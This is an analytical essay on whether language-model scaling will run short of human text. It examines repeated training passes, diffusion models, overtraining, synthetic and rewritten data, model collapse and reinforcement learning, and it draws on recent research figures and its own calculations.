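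With the right settings and ensembles, the loss kept falling as compute grew. The earlier method's lowest loss was 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP, while the new method reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. Without ensembles, the loss eventually rose even when the settings were adjusted, so the steady improvement depends on training several models. By the paper's rule of thumb, training a second model on 100 million tokens becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, some 7,000 times the compute of a single optimal pass (own calculation).

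### Diffusion language models

Some researchers have trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, as ordinary language models do. The masking changes on each pass over a text, so the model has different tokens to predict each time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models learn more from repeated text than ordinary models and outperform them given enough compute. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) likewise claims that they learn more from each distinct token.

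Later tests suggest that the masking was responsible, not the diffusion method. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that ordinary models matched or beat diffusion models when given similar protection against memorising. Xu and colleagues compared the two on 100 million tokens with a 257-million-parameter model. At the usual weight decay, diffusion had the lower loss, at 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model, which is close to a tie because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss.

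They then added masking to ordinary training. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the clean text and once from a copy with random tokens blanked out. This helped at every size they tried, and they estimate that adding it to strong weight decay helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. It takes an extra calculation for each piece of text.

### How far these methods close the gap

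A generous estimate is the equivalent of about 11 quadrillion tokens, which is the 300 trillion effective tokens multiplied by the 7.1-fold ceiling on undertraining and by the 5.17-fold gain from Kim and colleagues. This counts some gains twice, because the method that Kim and colleagues improved on already uses large models. Even so, a run of 10^35 FLOP would need about 50 times as much text, while the recalculated requirement of 23 quadrillion tokens is only about twice as much (own calculations).

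Applying the gain of 5.17 to the usable web is also a long extrapolation. Kim and colleagues measured it on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Their curves suggest that it stays about the same as datasets grow, but the usable web is more than 60,000 times larger than their largest dataset.

Choosing text more carefully adds little. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which better selection was worth about 20% more data and another in which it was worth less than a threefold increase. The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* also doubts that a new network design could solve the problem. It would have to improve on the transformer, the design behind current language models, by more than the transformer improved on its predecessor, and that improvement took more than 20 years. The experiments with fixed data partly answer this doubt, since changing settings and averaging models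 gave gains of two to five times with no new design. But closing a thousandfold gap would take several more gains of that size.

### Overtraining

Developers who train on more tokens per parameter than the optimum can use somewhat less data before they fall below it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion version on nearly 100 times. For a given compute budget, training at ten times the optimal ratio takes only about three times as much text, because the model is also about a third of the size.

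Overtraining wastes some training compute. With the corrected constants, a model at ten times the optimal ratio reaches the loss that an optimal run would reach with about 1.6 times less compute, or about 5.4 times less at 100 times the ratio (own calculations). In exchange, the model is three times cheaper to run in the first case and ten times cheaper in the second. If text became scarce, the cheapest response would be to return to the optimal ratio, which would cut the text needed by the same factor and lower the loss.

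A developer could still offer a small model by distilling a large one. *Musings on Text Data Wall* cites Google's Gemma 2, where training small models to copy a larger model's full probabilities seems to have given similar performance with half as many tokens.

### What a child learns from

People learn language from far less text than any of these models. The Skeptic takes this as evidence that language models do not really generalise, and argues that if a model's reasoning is still mediocre after training on the data a person would take in over 20,000 years, 2 billion years' worth might not be enough either. The Skeptic adds that a child who hears that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model has to be trained on an idea many times in many contexts.

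The difference is even larger if we compare only words. A child who heard 20,000 words a day, an assumed round number, would hear about 150 million words by the age of 20, or some 180 million tokens. GPT-4 processed about 70,000 times as many. The datasets of Kim and colleagues and of Baron and colleagues are about as large as the child's total, so their results roughly test how well current methods learn from a human amount of language. The methods do poorly on this test. The best extrapolated loss on 200 million tokens is 3.17, a perplexity of about 24, while Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited text would bring the loss to about 1.9, a perplexity of about 7 (own calculations).

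Patel's Believer replies that the child does not start from nothing. On this view, the genome encodes the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which drew on far more data than GPT-4's training did. This is a fair objection to the comparison, and a child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions. But the genome's 3 billion letters would fit in about 750 megabytes, the size of roughly 190 million tokens of text (own calculation), and only some of them concern the brain. Evolution is therefore more likely to have passed on a good way of learning than a large store of facts.

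If that is right, the human example shows that a much more data-efficient learner is possible, but not how to build one. Evolution produced such a learner without any text, using about 10^41 FLOP of computation by the estimate in Cotra's evolution anchor. A developer who had to repeat that search would run out of compute long before running out of training data.

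## Generated data and learning from feedback

A developer that has run out of human text can use a model to generate as much as it needs, because generating text takes less compute than training on it. Most generated text, though, restates what people have already written. Feedback from outside the model, such as results from a program that checks proofs, can teach it something new, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much it learns.

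### When a generated token counts as data

A generated token counts as data in the sense of the Chinchilla law if training on it lowers a model's loss on human text as much as a new human token would. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put a number on this with a modified law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the amount of new text, D′ is the amount a developer derives by repeating or paraphrasing that text, and η is the value of a derived token relative to a new one. Derived text is as useful as new text when η is 1 and useless when η is 0.

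Information theory gives a general reason to expect η to be low. A model's output depends only on its training text, its instructions and the random numbers that pick each token. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot make it more informative about its source. A second model therefore cannot learn anything about the world from the first model's output that a perfect learner couldn't have learned from the first model's training text.

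Real models miss much of what is in their training text, which is why repeated passes and ensembles help. A paraphrase may help by presenting a fact in a form that is easier to learn. The theorem also stops applying once something outside the model judges the output. A test suite shows whether a program works, an experiment shows whether a prediction holds, and a user's reaction shows whether an answer helped. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms, but it still gives the model the result of a calculation it had not done.

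Each verdict on whether an answer is right carries little information. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens each. The 100 verdicts carry about 8 bits in total. If a model of GPT-4's scale has a reducible loss of 0.08, 1,000 tokens of human text carry about 115 bits of evidence about what it still gets wrong. Counting the compute for the attempts, imitating text teaches the model about 500 times as much per FLOP (own calculations). Verdicts are still useful because they show whether an answer is right, which human text often doesn't. They also become more informative as the model improves, up to a full bit per attempt when it succeeds half the time. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from users, observation or experiments to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

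### The cost of generating text and of paying writers

Training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. Making the prediction accounts for 2N of this, and generating a token needs only that step. A model could therefore write the whole training set for another model of the same size with a third of the compute of the training run. Rewriting human documents takes twice as much compute as writing freely, because the model also has to read the source. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count 4N FLOP for each rewritten token, or two thirds of the compute needed to train on it. They assume that arithmetic speed, not memory speed, limits generation, which is often true when a developer generates many short documents at once.

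Generation can take much more compute when many attempts are discarded. If a filter keeps one token in ten, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training, and if it keeps one in 100, 33 times as much (own calculations). A smaller generator reduces the compute needed. A model with 8 billion parameters could write 580 quadrillion tokens, the full requirement at 10^35 FLOP, using about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, or about seven times the compute of the largest training run of 2026 (own calculation).

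Paying people to write costs far more than generating text with a model. The estimate of 70 trillion words a year from 10 million writers assumes that they work all 365 days. With 250 working days, they would produce 48 trillion words, or 60 trillion tokens. Even at the higher output, their text would cost over $2,000 per million tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter model could generate the same year's output with about a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run of 2026 (own calculations). People can supply information that no model has, so it makes more sense to pay them for expert knowledge, worked examples or problems with checkable answers than for general prose. A reinforcement learning run can use a few tens of thousands of problems, which is few enough to commission.

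### Model collapse

The best-known warning about generated data is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. When each generation of models is trained on the output of the previous one, the outputs become increasingly alike and less like human writing, because each generation loses some information about the original text. A finite sample can miss rare expressions. If an expression occurs on average once in a million documents, a sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of not containing it (own calculation), and a model trained on that sample cannot learn it.

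Later work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues made stronger claims. According to the summary in Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Dohmatob's team found that a single round of training on generated text could sharply raise test loss, and that generated text could cause collapse even if it made up only 1% of the training data. The second finding came from a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories. The theory behind the claims used simplified models such as regression.

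Full collapse happens only if each model generation's output replaces the human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a mixture of human and generated text reduced the damage. Developers have no reason to discard the human text they already have, so a gradual loss of variety is a smaller danger for them than the early experiments suggest. The web text they collect in future could still lose variety if models write a growing share of it and nobody can tell which parts are generated.

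### Experiments with rewritten text

Kang and colleagues tested single-round training on a much larger scale, training over 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters on topics sampled from the web.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, models with large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but the results for textbook chapters resembled the pattern predicted for collapse. Text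 generated by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

The speed-up probably overstates how much rewriting can reduce the need for text, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. They describe rewriting as similar to an aggressive quality filter, and the effective stock already accounts for such filtering. Roberts and colleagues also found that rewriting helped a strong web dataset less than a weaker one.

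Qin and colleagues started from filtered text and asked how the value of a paraphrase changes with scale. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of new text, plus as many as 16 paraphrases of each document. The total value of the paraphrases levelled off, and it levelled off sooner for larger models. Their formula for the ceiling R*, the most that derived text can add as a multiple of the original, is

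R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

with negative exponents, so the ceiling falls as the model grows and as text becomes more plentiful. The table shows what a collection with 20 tokens per parameter can be worth at most, with the original text included (own calculations from the published constants).

| Model size | With unlimited paraphrases | With unlimited repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 36 times | 15 times |
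| 600 million parameters | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.03 times | 2.5 times |

The last row extrapolates more than tenfold beyond the largest model they trained. If the extrapolation holds, paraphrasing would be useless at the scale of leading models.

Roberts and colleagues dispute this. They fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rewritten text and counts the compute spent on rewriting, and used it to plan a model with 22 billion parameters. They fitted the law to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and it predicted the loss at 10^22 FLOP to within 1.1%. The best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The resulting model averaged 0.983 bits per byte on 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained only on human text. Bits per byte is a form of loss that doesn't depend on how a developer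 divides text into tokens.

The information argument helps to explain this result. The model that did the rewriting had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code that was scarce in the human text Roberts and colleagues used, so its rewrites could add knowledge from outside that text. The loss fell by 1.4% on Wikipedia articles but by 37% on a collection of code, which alone accounts for a third of the average improvement (own calculations). A developer training the most capable model in the world has already used all the text it can get, so it has no rewriting model trained on data it lacks.

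Their other experiment is closer to that developer's situation. They fixed the human text at 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter, the same size as the final model, on that text alone. They then tuned the rewriter on only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so it could gain very little outside knowledge. Models trained only on the original text began to get worse after about three passes. Adding rewrites avoided this, and at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. A model can evidently learn more from a text and its own paraphrases of it than from the text alone, as the theorem allows for an imperfect learner.

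These methods save a modest amount of human text compared with the gap between the text needed and the effective stock, which is 3.3 orders of magnitude at 10^35 FLOP. If 30% of the training tokens can be rewrites, the need for human text falls by 0.15 orders of magnitude, and if 71% can, it falls by 0.5. The full 5- to 10-fold speed-up would reduce it by 0.7 to 1.0 orders of magnitude if the speed-up came entirely from needing less text (own calculations). Part of the saving overlaps with the gains from repeated passes, because both get more out of the same text.

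### Reinforcement learning and underlying ability

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a problem rather than on predicting human text. The model tries the problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Skeptic doubted that this could replace missing text, arguing that novel reasoning has no clear win condition, unlike the board game Go, and that searching through possible thoughts would take an enormous amount of compute on top of what scaling already needs. The Skeptic also claimed that RL only brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody had shown it could increase the underlying ones.

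The claim was already false for games in 2023. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Villalobos and colleagues also cite AlphaGeometry, a system trained entirely on generated attempts at geometry problems. The Skeptic accepted that self-play works in Go, so the dispute is about language models.

The compute objection has not held up well either. In recent experiments, the model writes several complete answers to each problem, with no tree search. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% of the compute of its pretraining. That share cannot stay so low. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's share would bring RL compute to almost four times that of pretraining (own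 calculation).

Whether RL creates new ability is harder to settle. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counting the problems it solves at least once. If the original model solves as many problems as the RL-trained model, given enough attempts, RL has only made existing solutions more likely. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that the original model solved more problems when both had many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the opposite after longer training.

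Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can either reduce or increase the number of problems a model solves within many attempts. They trained two models, with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained models succeeded more on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, the first-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

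They also compared the strategies the 14-billion-parameter model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, but the original model might have used it in a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability between a model's existing strategies can make it solve either more or fewer problems within a fixed number of attempts. So even the gains on BoxNet don't prove that RL taught the model a new strategy.

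*Primitives and Paths* (2026) says a prominent view is that RL amplifies what a model learned in pretraining. It cites experiments in which changing the pretraining text changed the behaviour that RL strengthened. It also warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

The Skeptic's claim is therefore still defensible in the strict sense, but it matters less than it seemed to in 2023. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 95% at each step, it completes the task 60% of the time (own calculation). The original model could already do each step some of the time, but only the trained model can do the whole task in practice. The Believer made nearly the same argument, predicting that RL would raise a success rate of 1 in 100 to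 10 in 100 and then 90, after which developers could move on to longer tasks. The research results of 2026 fit that prediction better than the Skeptic's, but they came partly from better pretraining, so they don't show what RL can do on its own.

### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how RL improves with compute, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. The share of answers that are correct follows an S-shaped curve:

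R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for RL, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted its results up to 100,000 hours.

This curve describes training on a fixed set of problems, whereas in the pretraining law compute and text increase together. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by going through the same set of about 53,000 problems repeatedly. The model needed no additional human text, but its performance had a ceiling. If B is 1, using ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points (own calculation). Better methods and a larger model both raised the ceiling. One change to the numerical precision of the final layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

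To test such predictions, Cheng and colleagues extended two of their own runs to nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate per doubling of compute, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for code and planning.

What the model learned in pretraining also affects how much RL can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), studied this with chess, where they could control everything the model had seen. The loss after pretraining predicted how well the model would play after a given amount of RL, and the rate of improvement during RL rose roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, among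 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learn mathematics more efficiently from RL. Under the same small compute budget, however, a 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps.

If the chess result carries over to language, a developer with twice as much pretraining text would get about twice as much from each additional unit of RL training. A shortage of text would therefore still slow progress, but the amount of text would no longer be the only thing that determines how fast progress is.

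### How far the gains spread

RL is easiest where a program can check the answer, but most valuable work can't be checked that way. Training on checkable problems would still help if the skills carried over to other work. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effects on coding, knowledge, planning and general tasks were mixed. On many of these tests, one of their two models improved while the other got worse, although both were trained on the same problems. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but brought no general benefit. Training the models to imitate 40,000 correct solutions written by a stronger model made them worse at a wider range of other tasks than RL did.

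Those tests mostly have answers that a program can score, so they show little about work that is hard to judge. Developers can have another model act as the judge, as the Believer had in mind when arguing that models are better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it. But a judge that learned from the same text adds no outside information, and the data processing inequality applies to its verdicts as well. Its verdicts can still make a model more consistent with what the judge learned. Real experiments and users provide outside information, but they are slower and more expensive than a test suite. Villalobos and colleagues thought generated data most promising where checking is easy and were unsure whether it would work elsewhere, which is still the main uncertainty.

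### What a count of missing tokens measures

The tokens a model generates during RL cannot be subtracted from the 580 quadrillion tokens. Each of Cheng's runs on mathematics produced up to 27 billion tokens from 48,000 problems (own calculation), but no published law converts such tokens into an equivalent amount of human text. Pretraining lowers the loss on human writing, while RL raises the success rate on tasks and may not lower that loss at all.

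The gap in orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable measure of how far developers are from the text needed to reach a given pretraining loss by imitation. The Direct Approach defines its benchmark by that loss, so the gap applies to anyone who follows that route to 10^35 FLOP. The gap is a much weaker guide to when a model will be able to do a particular job. Increasingly, the scarce inputs for mathematics and programming are good problems, reliable checkers, compute for attempts, and a base model strong enough to succeed some of the time. For work that nobody can check easily, models still depend mostly on imitating people, and a shortage of good human examples could hold them back long before the total number of tokens does.
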